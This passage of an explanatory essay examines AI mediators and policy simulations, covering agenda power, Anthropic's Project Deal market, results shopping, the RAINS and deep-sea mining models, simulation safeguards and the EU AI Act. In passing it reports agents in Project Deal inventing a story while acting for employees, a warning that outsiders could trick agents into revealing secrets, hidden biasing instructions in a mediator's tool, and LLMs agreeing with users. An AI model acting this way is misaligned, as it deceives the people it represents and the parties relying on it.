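Sometimes voters don't know what they want either, because it depends on what the policy would do. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023) models a proposer who decides how much information to produce about the policy's effects. Suppose the extra school money would pay for smaller classes. The deciding voter would want to spend 70 if smaller classes help children learn and 30 if they don't, and everyone considers the two equally likely.

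Without a simulation, the voter goes by the average of 50 and accepts up to 80, because the paper assumes that her dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from her ideal. If the superintendent commissions a simulation that reveals the truth, he gets 90 if smaller classes help and 40 if they don't. That averages 65, so he does better by not running it. The voter does worse when he doesn't run it, because half the time she approves 80 when she would have wanted to spend 30.

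Nobody in this example publishes a false number, and a critic who checked every published simulation for errors would find none.

### Making one offer after another

An AI mediator can write a new draft in seconds, so a controller can make many proposals, each based on the result of the last. Suppose three regions receive 30 each from a ministry that would like to keep the money, and a majority of the regions can approve a change:

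| | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Ministry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| First vote | 35 | 35 | 0 | 20 |
| Second vote | 36 | 0 | 1 | 53 |
| Third vote | 0 | 1 | 2 | 87 |

Each proposal leaves two regions better off than they were just before it, so all three pass if the regions don't look ahead. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) prove in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* that, in a wide range of settings, an agenda setter who can keep proposing gets her favourite outcome from any starting point, even when voters do look ahead.

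These results depend on strong assumptions. Rosenthal acknowledges in *The Setter Model* (2012) that his model imposes "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. The voter can't amend the school budget or propose her own. If a rival could propose a budget of 50, that budget would easily beat 80. If each region had a veto, as states do over a treaty, region 3 would have blocked the first proposal.

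An AI mediator's power therefore depends on the procedure around it. The Habermas Machine showed groups one draft out of every 16, which gave its designers some agenda power, although participants then voted and wrote critiques. A ministry that published a single AI summary of a consultation and asked parliament to approve the result unchanged would be much closer to the superintendent's position.

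### First drafts in the Ukraine talks

States can reject a draft and write another, but the first draft can still influence what they argue about. In November 2025, the United States outlined a 28-point peace plan for Ukraine. Gândul, citing Reuters, reports that the plan was based on a document that Russians had written and given to American officials. European and Ukrainian leaders objected strongly because the plan favoured Moscow's demands. Their objections show that it wasn't a take-it-or-leave-it offer, but they still had to respond to terms that came from the other side. Nothing in this account suggests that AI wrote any part of either text.

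A year later, the Russian envoy Kirill Dmitriev suggested asking an AI how to make an agreement better reflect Russia's position. According to TASS's *AI assists in preparing for talks*, he added that Russian models could help prepare geopolitical breakthroughs.

Dmitriev spoke after Russia, Ukraine and the United States had resumed three-way talks in Abu Dhabi earlier that month, following a nine-month break, according to Defence24's *Russia aims to become an AI superpower*. He didn't say whether he had used AI to prepare for any negotiation, or which model he had in mind. He warned that people must verify the results every time and that leaving everything to AI would be very dangerous.

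Lawyers and speechwriters have always tried to make texts better reflect their own side's position, and Ukraine could ask an AI to do the same for its side. The advantage would go to the side with the better model, or the one whose draft the mediator adopts. It would be more worrying if a mediator's own tool contained an instruction like Dmitriev's and the other side didn't know.

### Project Deal

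The best evidence on what a better model is worth comes from people selling their old belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that the AI company ran among its own staff in San Francisco in December 2025. It worked like this:

1. Each of 69 employees got a budget of $100 and had a short interview with Claude, Anthropic's LLM, about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. They could also tell it how to negotiate.
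2. Anthropic turned each interview into instructions for an AI agent, meaning a copy of Claude that could act for the employee.
3. The agents advertised goods, haggled and closed deals on Slack, a workplace chat platform. Employees couldn't intervene or approve a deal.
4. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, its most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model.
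5. Employees rated the results of all four versions. Only then did Anthropic reveal which one was real, and people exchanged the goods.

The real market used only Opus. Its agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, across more than 500 listed items. The comparison between models comes from running all four versions with the same people and goods.

In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Anthropic also compared prices for the same item across the four markets and found that Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average, while Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so each difference was roughly 12–13% of the price. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

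In the real market, the average person sold about 2.7 items and bought about 2.7. Over that many deals, having Haiku instead of Opus would cost someone a total of about $14, when everyone started with $100.

Yet people hardly seemed to notice. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals averaged 4.05 with Opus agents and 4.06 with Haiku agents. Satisfaction was slightly higher with Opus, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred them with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

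This result makes sense given what people can see. Someone who would have accepted $30 for a bike and gets $38 has done well by her own standard, and she won't know about the $65 sale in the other market unless somebody shows her. Similarly, country A might be pleased with 41% of the river without knowing that B would have given up 55%. However, Anthropic showed people all four sets of results before they ranked them, and many still didn't prefer the one from the stronger model. Perhaps they cared more about which items they got than about a few dollars.

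Telling an agent to bargain harder didn't help much either. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, nearly all of it because they started with higher asking prices. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. Anthropic notes that other research has found larger effects from instructions, and IFIT's chatbots gave much better conflict advice with one paragraph added to their instructions. Good instructions may therefore improve advice more than bargaining, but this is far from settled.

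The agents also misrepresented people in small ways. One made up a story about having just moved into a new home while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog. Another bought an employee the exact snowboard he already owned. Claude had guessed his taste remarkably well but not what he needed, so the purchase matched his preference without serving his interest.

The experiment has many limits. The participants were all volunteers who worked for Anthropic, which also made the models, ran the market and analysed the results. The sums were small, and the market wasn't especially competitive. The price estimates rely on completed sales, so Anthropic warns that they may overstate Opus's effect if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities. Only 52 people finished the survey, too few to show that nobody noticed a difference.

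Nobody was negotiating on behalf of a country, either. A foreign ministry would have experts check each offer, and it could refuse to let an AI close a deal. But the experts might compare an offer only with the least the ministry would accept, which wouldn't tell them how much more it could have got.

As the operator of Project Deal, Anthropic also held price information from both sides of every possible sale. Nothing suggests that it misused this information, but a company running talks between states would have the same kind of access. Anthropic also warns that outsiders might trick AI agents into revealing secrets or taking actions their owners don't want. A rival might therefore gain some control of a mediator's tool without owning it.

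### Picking the result you like

In a political party, the people who control a simulation may be trying to persuade their own colleagues. In *Fake Plastic Voters*, Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) ask when parties can use focus groups in which AI-simulated voters discuss a message or policy. They note that people in Britain's Labour Party selectively used or leaked findings from human focus groups to help their faction. They warn that simulation could lead to "results shopping", in which someone keeps commissioning simulations until one gives the answer they want.

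Simulations are quick to repeat, which gives whoever controls them more chances to get a favorable result. Suppose a faction wants evidence that voters like its policy, and each study has a 20% chance of providing it by luck. If human focus groups take weeks and the faction has time for two, its chance of getting at least one favorable result is 36% (1 − 0.8²). If it can run ten simulations in an afternoon, the chance is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). It can then show the party leader a favorable run and leave out the rest. Rewording the instructions between runs makes a favorable result even easier to get, since small changes in wording can change the results.

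Novelli and colleagues warn of this but don't report a documented case with AI. Factions can also cherry-pick polls, and a leader who knows how easy simulations are to run may give their results less weight. But she can judge the evidence only if she knows how many simulations the faction ran, and the faction controls that information too.

James He, a co-founder of the AI-persona company Artificial Societies, sells simulations but told the New Statesman (2026) that they shouldn't replace contact with voters, and that people who want to be effective in a democracy should talk to real people. His company's product is popular with large businesses, so he can perhaps be selective about political work. Campaigns could also use simulations against their opponents' voters, which would be a more serious misuse.

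### Rich and poor delegations

If better models lead to better deals, unequal access to them gives some negotiators an advantage. *The Future of Diplomacy* (Guru, 2025), an opinion piece for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, argues that custom negotiation tools may be too expensive for less technologically advanced countries. It adds that ready-made products often come from countries with different priorities and may subtly influence the diplomats who use them. Novelli and colleagues are similarly concerned that only rich political parties may be able to afford simulations built on detailed data about real voters.

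An AI that reads quickly could also help a delegation of two more than a large foreign ministry, which already has people to read every draft. Guru gives the example of the Cognitive Trade Advisor, which the International Chamber of Commerce developed with IBM. It analyses trade agreements and answers questions about them in plain language, which cuts the time delegates need to prepare. Vivian Balakrishnan's homemade assistant shows that a minister of a small country can build something useful without a large budget. In the UN talks on the Law of the Sea, an outside computer model helped delegations that had none of their own.

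Both effects seem plausible, and neither Guru nor Novelli measures which is larger. Cheap tools probably help small delegations most with reading and preparation, which they lack the staff to do, while expensive tools may help large delegations most in the bargaining. A small state could then arrive much better prepared than before and still get a worse deal than it would against an opponent without AI.

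### Depending on a few suppliers

Many of the simulations described above ran on OpenAI's models. A government that relies on one company's model depends on that company for access, prices and updates. Even a well-meant update can make a model's advice worse. Gemini, for example, got worse at IFIT's conflict-advice test within a year, and a mediator who relied on it might not have noticed, just as the Haiku users did not. If both sides in a dispute use the same supplier, its model's leanings could affect the advice both sides receive.

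A country can avoid this dependence by building its own model, but that model may be weaker. Defence24 quotes Maxim Oreshkin, a senior Kremlin official, as saying that Russian models may be 6–12 months behind but understand local culture and history better. He has an obvious interest in making the trade-off sound attractive. Still, a government might reasonably accept somewhat worse bargaining in return for knowing that a foreign company can't read its instructions or switch off its system. Most countries can't afford to train a leading model. They could run a freely downloadable one on their own computers, which would protect their secrets, but the developer would still influence how it behaves.

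Dependence can also grow inside an organisation. Novelli and colleagues expect campaign staff to choose simulations that take hours over focus groups that take weeks. After several elections, a party may have few people left who can tell polite agreement from real enthusiasm, and would then struggle to check the simulation even if it wanted to. The researchers concede that a party with no tradition of focus group research has less to lose, and that cheap simulations might give it some evidence where it had none.

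### Human mediators have power and leanings too

Human mediators have agenda power too. At Camp David in 1978, American mediators repeatedly redrafted a single text in response to comments from Egypt and Israel. This gave the Americans a lot of influence over the terms, and it also produced an agreement. Somebody has to write the first draft, and the parties may prefer a mediator's version to their enemy's. A human mediator can also favour one side, leak a secret or leave out a party that is inconvenient to invite.

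Neutrality isn't always an advantage, either. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argues in *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) that a party may believe a mediator's bad news only if the mediator is on its side. Suppose the mediator knows whether A would accept 42% of the river or hold out for 50%, but B doesn't. A mediator who cares only about reaching a deal will always say 50%, because A would accept 50% in either case, so B learns nothing. A mediator who also wants B to keep its water would say 42% whenever that was enough, so B has good reason to believe this mediator when it says 50%.

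By this logic, an openly partisan AI could be useful. If a Russian system built to serve Russian interests predicted that Ukraine would never accept some term, Moscow might believe it sooner than it would believe an American system. But a tool that favours Russia can give credible bad news only to Russia, and Ukraine would need its own. The tool also has to report conclusions its user won't like. LLMs tend to agree with their users, and one just instructed to strengthen Russia's case may be especially unlikely to report that the case has failed.

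Kydd's argument also requires the parties to know which side the mediator is on. Diplomats can often infer a human envoy's side from her government's alliances and her past behaviour. With an LLM, they may not know what instructions the commissioner gave it, or whether the developer has changed it since the last round of talks. If the system has a hidden instruction to start at 54%, B can't make allowances for it as it could for a mediator it knows favours A.

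## Which safeguards would catch a misrepresentation?

Opposing states came to rely on the same computer model at least twice before LLMs existed. In the first case, a UN conference on the law of the sea in the 1970s had to decide what companies should pay to mine metals on the deep seabed, beyond any country's waters. Optimists valued the metals at hundreds of billions of dollars, but nobody had mined them commercially, so delegates could only guess what a company could afford.

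### A mining model that changed two positions

*Getting to Yes* (1981), Roger Fisher and William Ury's negotiation handbook, describes a dispute over fees for deep-sea mining. India, speaking for developing countries, proposed an initial fee of $60 million per mining site, and the United States wanted no initial fee. Neither side moved until delegates learned that a team at MIT, led by J. D. Nyhart, had built a model of the costs of deep-sea mining. They could use it to see how any proposed fee would affect a mining company's finances.

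Delegates ran their own proposals through the model. When the Indian representative asked about the initial fee he had proposed, he learned that it would make mining almost impossible, because companies would have to pay it five years before a mine earned anything. If a company needs a return of 15% a year, $60 million paid five years early costs it as much as $121 million paid when the income starts (60 × 1.15⁵). He said he would reconsider. The American delegates, who had relied mostly on figures from mining companies, changed their position after learning from the model that companies could afford some initial fee.

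Sebenius (1982), in *The computer as mediator*, examines this case and three others. He had analysed proposals for the conference himself, so he was not a detached observer. He argues that a model can do some of a mediator's traditional work if it appears independent and credible. For example, it is easier for negotiators to say that the model convinced them than to concede to an opponent.

MIT published the model through a research programme that the US government helped to fund, so developing countries had good reason to be suspicious of it. Its origin probably did less to win their trust than their ability to question the model and the fact that its results were unwelcome to the Americans too.

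Sebenius also warns that models may be irrelevant when negotiators' basic values clash. In 1982 the United States refused to sign the finished treaty, mainly because the Reagan administration objected to its rules on seabed mining. A better cost estimate couldn't settle how much control an international body should have over the seabed. Nobody could check the estimates against a working mine, either. Commercial mining had still not begun in March 2023, when an MIT researcher presented an updated financial model to the International Seabed Authority, which regulates such mining (IISD, 2023).

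### RAINS and the acid rain talks

The second model had a larger role. RAINS came from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute in Austria, which began work on it in 1983. Sulphur from power stations was falling as acid rain, often in other countries, so European governments had to agree on cuts across the Iron Curtain. The model worked roughly like this:

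1. Estimate how much each country emits, and what it would cost to emit less.
2. Calculate where the wind carries the pollution.
3. Compare what falls on each area with its critical load, the amount of acid an ecosystem can take every year without long-term damage. Soils formed from limestone neutralise acid, so they can take more than granite soils.
4. Search for the cheapest set of cuts that meets a chosen environmental target.

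*How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems* (Hordijk and Amann, 2007) describes how the RAINS model changed negotiations over sulphur emissions. Governments had agreed in 1985 to cut emissions by 30% each, and negotiators were planning to follow this with a uniform 60% cut. RAINS showed that targeted cuts would protect more of the environment for less money.

For example, suppose countries X and Y each emit 100 units of pollution. X's pollution lands on granite and costs 1 million per unit to cut, while Y's lands on limestone and costs 3 million. A uniform 60% cut costs 60 + 180 = 240 million. If X cuts 90 units and Y cuts 10, the total is 90 + 30 = 120 million, and the granite receives 10 units of pollution instead of 40. But X now pays 90 million instead of 60 million. The model can find the cheapest plan, but it can't determine whether Y should compensate X.

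In 1992 the negotiators asked IIASA to analyse several scenarios. In one, 7% of ecosystems would remain above their critical loads, compared with 30% in 1990. That scenario, with minor changes, became the basis of a treaty that 33 governments agreed to in Oslo in 1994. Because the negotiators had asked for scenarios they could compare, they kept more control over the agenda than they would have had if IIASA had recommended a single plan.

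Hordijk and Amann credit the trust in RAINS partly to IIASA's funding from both East and West and to a team drawn from many countries. IIASA also reviewed the input data with each country separately and later put the model and its data online. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare list reasons the researcher Tuinstra gave in 1999, including that the countries supplied the data and that the talks compared three models.

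This account comes mostly from the developers, since both Hordijk and Amann led work on RAINS. IIASA's *The RAINS Model* claims that a later treaty on several pollutants couldn't have been negotiated without such a model. That's hard to test, and *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* points out that governments had managed the 1985 cut without one. Europe's sulphur emissions fell by more than 60% over 20 years, but this was partly because countries changed how they produced energy.

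Access to the same model also didn't make the countries equal. Those that had pushed for the policy already had their own models and expertise, while latecomers such as Spain tended to follow and see the resulting rules as a constraint.

### Could an LLM earn the same trust?

RAINS and the MIT model described smoke and mining costs, while governments still spoke for themselves about what they wanted. When an LLM simulates a government, or estimates for a mediator what the government would accept, its output replaces part of what the government would have said. A delegate who doubts an estimate of sulphur emissions can ask to see the measurements, but there is no similar record of how much water country A would settle for. LLM tools therefore need more scrutiny than the older models received, though they could meet some of the same conditions.

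A system can be partly independent in origin. An institute funded by rival countries could choose the documents, write the instructions and run the system. But it would probably have to build on a model that a company had already trained, and so would inherit that company's choices. The institute could still compare several base models and publish the differences.

The assumptions would be only partly visible. The institute could publish its instructions, its source documents and any formula it uses to rank proposals, but not a list of the LLM's values, because nobody has one. So it makes sense to keep the LLM out of any step that a formula can do. For example, an LLM might extract the terms of 300 treaties, while a published formula ranks the possible deals.

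Each side could run the tool itself if the institute gave both the same frozen version of a freely downloadable model. This would protect them from secret updates and let them test the tool in private. For example, Country B could swap the countries' names in the river dispute and see whether the proposal changed. If it did, B would have found a bias that reading the instructions might not reveal.

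A delegation that can run the mediator privately can try a thousand versions of its opening statement and submit the one that gets the best proposal. RAINS mostly avoided this problem because IIASA could check a country's emissions against its fuel use, but a mediator can't easily check a claim that 60% of the river is a matter of national survival. It seems safer to let both sides test the tool on made-up disputes before the talks, then freeze it and record every input during them, though the practice would still teach them something about how to exaggerate.

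### When an accurate simulation is the danger

A government could use a simulation of how immigrants respond to policy to design better housing support, or to find out which enforcement tactics would drive out the most people. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) gives this as an example of dual use, where the same technology can help or harm. Its other example is a crowd simulation like the one for the graduation ceremony, which could show an attacker where people would get stuck.

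Luo and colleagues, who are at the University of California, Berkeley, propose three preconditions for letting simulations inform important decisions.

Governments should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results. Suppose past policy kept immigrants out of certain jobs, and a simulation trained on the resulting data predicts that few of them will apply for such jobs. The prediction may match the records perfectly while presenting the effects of exclusion as a fact about immigrants. Once it enters an official report, later modellers may use it as their baseline. Luo and colleagues would therefore require modellers to validate the simulation against what the community reports, gather calibration data with its participation, and describe the behaviour the model can't capture. Modellers who can't meet these conditions should leave the group out and say so prominently.

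The second safeguard is participation. Luo and colleagues want community members to help choose the scenarios, the outcomes to measure and the assumptions about behaviour before anyone builds the model, not just comment on finished results. Members should later receive the results in plain language and have a formal chance to dispute how they are interpreted. The official's question about ramps in the graduation simulation shows how useful such input can be, though a wheelchair user would probably have raised it earlier.

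The third is accountability, which has three parts:

- The official record names who commissioned the simulation, who chose the scenarios and who validated it.
- The organisation that commissioned it doesn't control the validation.
- People affected by the decision have a formal way to challenge the simulation and its use.

Luo and colleagues point out that American discrimination law requires a decision traceable to an identifiable actor. If a family loses a benefit because of a choice hidden in a simulation, and the developer, the ministry and the minister blame one another, the family may have no one to sue. Luo and colleagues also ask developers to publish and update reports on how they built and validated each simulation, who should interpret it, and how it has succeeded or failed in use.

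These demands are sensible, but they work better against a careless government than a hostile one. An agency that wants to maximise deportations has no reason to follow voluntary rules. Participation could even help the agency, because immigrants who correct the simulation's mistakes make it more accurate. A community would be safer if it could also withdraw its data or block the simulation's reuse for enforcement. Even then, a government with access to the model might ignore these limits, so for some groups the best protection may be not to build the simulation.

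Luo and colleagues also count any divergence between the model and the community's reports as a failure of the model, which seems too strong. People can be wrong about how they would respond to a rule they have never faced, and a community's representatives may not speak for all its members. A disagreement is a good reason to investigate, without assuming which side is wrong.

They expect governments to adopt these simulations slowly, which would leave time to establish norms, and think voluntary guidelines can work while the field is small. This is less reassuring because companies already sell simulated voters. Another risk is holding simulations to a higher standard than the alternative. If a ministry drops a simulation because validation is too expensive and relies on an official's unwritten hunch instead, its prediction of what immigrants will do is still unvalidated.

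### Checking a simulation before paying for a survey

Validating a simulation with real people costs money, so it would help to reject bad simulations first. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour propose two inexpensive checks in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (2026), a paper for the AI conference AAAI. They tried nine LLMs and several ways of instructing or training them, and none passed the full assessment. Their 2025 preprint of the same title gives detailed results for seven older LLMs, including GPT-4 and three versions of GPT-3.5.

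The simulated people rated on a six-point scale how much claims would harm particular groups. Fact-checkers could use such ratings to decide which claims to examine first.

The first check is for logical consistency. If simulated men rate a claim at 2 on average and simulated women at 4, the average person should come out somewhere between them:

average = q × men + (1 − q) × women

Here q is the share of men in the population, so it has to be between 0 and 1. An average of 3 gives q = 0.5, but an average of 5 gives q = −0.5, which is impossible. The weak version of the check requires possible values of q on most claims, and the strong version requires the same q throughout a topic. For example:

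| Claim | Men | Women | Average person | Implied share of men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 75% |
| Second | 3 | 5 | 4.5 | 25% |

The simulation passes the weak version because each average is possible on its own, but it fails the strong one because no single population can be both three-quarters male and one-quarter male.

The preprint reports this check for 64 combinations of four LLMs, four divisive topics and four ways of asking for the average view. Only 13 passed the weak version when it required possible averages on 80% of claims, and two passed when it required them on 90%. In the strong version, 13 combinations had a stable population.

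Failing the check is weaker evidence against the simulation when the groups barely differ. If simulated men, women and average people all gave the same answers apart from random variation, the average people's answer would fall between the other two only about a third of the time. The simulation would then fail mainly because it had erased the difference between men and women, a fault that the second check measures more directly.

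The second check compares the simulation with what people who know the subject expect. Men and women should agree about "A circle is round", but earlier research suggests that they will differ over claims about abortion. These are some of the gaps between simulated women's and men's ratings:

| LLM | Gap on obvious facts and falsehoods | Gap on abortion claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 version | 0.45 | 3.42 |
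| GPT-4 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3 | −0.29 | 0.13 |
| Titan | 0.33 | 0.61 |

The study also included about 1,600 ratings from real people. The older GPT-3.5 overstated the real gap between men and women on abortion by 1.65 points, while GPT-4 understated it by 1.70. The real gap was about 1.8 points, so GPT-4 almost removed it. A user who had seen only GPT-4's sensible answers about circles would have had no reason to expect this error.

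After further training on human ratings of 40 claims, a GPT-3.5 model passed the second check on every topic, both against expectations and against the real ratings. But its score on the weak consistency check fell from 44% to 19%. A ministry might reasonably use this version to estimate how men and women differ, but it shouldn't use it to estimate the national average.

A simulation can pass both checks and still be inaccurate. Ratings of 2 for men, 4 for women and 3 overall are consistent even if real people would say 5, 6 and 5.5. The second check also depends on whose expectations it uses. If officials expect immigrants to oppose a policy because of a stereotype, a simulation that repeats the stereotype will pass. The checks can rule out a simulation before anyone collects real people's answers, but a simulation that passes still needs to be compared with those answers.

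### What each safeguard leaves uncaught

No single safeguard covers all the errors described so far, because a survey can't find a hidden instruction and a published instruction can't show what people think. This table compares six of them:

| Safeguard | Error it can catch | Error it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Surveying the people simulated | A wrong account of what a group thinks now | Wrong predictions of how people will respond to a new policy |
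| Trying several social welfare functions | A "best" policy that depends on one set of weights | Wrong estimates of each policy's effects |
| Comparing several models | A mistake peculiar to one model | A mistake they all share |
| Asking each party to sign off its own account | Honest mistakes and unauthorised disclosures | Claims the party knows are false |
| Giving the parties joint control | Secret instructions and one-sided changes | Harm to people outside the talks |
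| Disclosing methods and all runs | Cherry-picked scenarios and results | Values inside an LLM that nobody has measured |

Even a small survey can expose a large error in how a simulation represents a minority. In the earlier example, 80% of a minority opposed a policy, but the simulation put their opposition at 25%, the majority's figure. A random sample of just 30 people from the minority would have a margin of error of about 14 points, far smaller than the 55-point error. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 250 people. A ministry on a tight budget could therefore start by checking many small groups for large errors instead of measuring one group precisely. Surveys can't show what would have happened under a policy the government didn't adopt, so forecasts need other tests.

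Several social welfare functions can give the same wrong answer if they use the same wrong inputs, such as figures in which a ministry has merged a poor group with a richer one. The choice of groups therefore needs checking first.

Agreement between models is easy to overrate. Suppose three models each have a 10% chance of wrongly reporting that a government would accept a ceasefire. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together only 0.1% of the time. If all three learned from the same misleading news reports, that could rise to 10%. LLMs share much of their training data, and Mazeika and colleagues found that their preferences are increasingly similar. Comparing an LLM with a conventional economic model is a better check, because the two are less likely to be wrong for the same reason. Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because it means at least one model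 is wrong.

Sign-off works well for preventing unwanted disclosures. If the tenant in the rent dispute sees the mediator's summary before her landlord does, she can delete the statement that she would pay £1,050. But sign-off works badly when a party misstates its needs to gain an advantage. Suppose an AI mediator correctly infers that country A needs 40% of the river and asks A to confirm this, but A changes the figure to 50% and signs. A has now approved a less accurate account than the one it rejected, and the mediator can't openly use the better estimate without accusing A of lying.

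A party can also sign a poor account of itself in good faith. The people with weaker agents in Project Deal hardly noticed they had done worse, so they would probably have approved their deals if asked. A government may also sign for people it doesn't represent well. A's foreign minister could approve a summary that never mentions the fishing village, and the village would have no chance to object.

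Joint control has the same gap. If A and B must both approve any change to the tool, each will look for instructions that favour the other, because it stands to lose from them. IIASA's reviews of each country's data had a similar advantage, since neighbours downwind had reason to care if a country understated its emissions. But neither A nor B loses anything if the tool ignores the village. The people an error would harm have to be able to see it and object, so participation matters most for groups without a seat at the talks.

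Disclosure is most useful when it starts before the results are known. If the faction in the results-shopping example has to register all ten simulations in advance, the party leader will typically see about two favourable results and eight others, whereas publishing only the method of the run it chose would show her one well-documented favourable result. Disclosure also has to reach someone who understands it, which didn't happen with Negishi weights. In a mediation, the mediator should publish the instructions but keep each side's confidential answers private, because publishing those answers would reveal the sides' reservation values.

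CSIS suggests starting with a narrow pilot, which would let mediators try such safeguards together. The pilot could include deliberate errors, such as a hidden instruction to start at 54% or a made-up red line for one party, with a record kept of which safeguard catches them. This would test the safeguards better than only asking participants whether they liked the tool.

### What the EU's AI Act covers

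The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts extra duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that help a court research facts and law and apply the law to a case. They also include systems used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution, which settles disputes outside court through procedures such as arbitration and mediation. The Act's preamble adds that the outcome should have legal effects for the parties. An AI that assessed the rent dispute for an arbitration body would probably count as high-risk. One that only passed offers between tenant and landlord might not, because it wouldn't be applying the law.

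Talks between states mostly fall outside this description. The Act doesn't mention them in this category, and diplomats who divide a river or agree a ceasefire are usually making a political bargain rather than applying law to facts. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which would exclude some tools for peace talks. A tribunal that rules on a border under international law fits the description better, so an AI that helped its judges could arguably be high-risk if the Act applied to that tribunal at all.

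Most policy simulations are also outside the list. It covers systems that decide whether a particular person qualifies for a public benefit, but a simulation of what the benefit would cost doesn't decide anyone's claim. The ministry's simulation in the earlier example could therefore misjudge how 1,000 people would respond to a new benefit without being classed as high-risk.

For systems that do qualify, the duties include managing risks, checking data quality, keeping records, allowing human oversight and testing for accuracy. These overlap with several of the Berkeley demands, though the Act doesn't require developers to design a system together with the people it models. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the list of uses that includes dispute resolution, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products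 such as machinery, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in the National Law Review. Until December 2027, an arbitration body in the EU can use such a system without meeting the high-risk duties, and diplomats will probably still be free of them after that.
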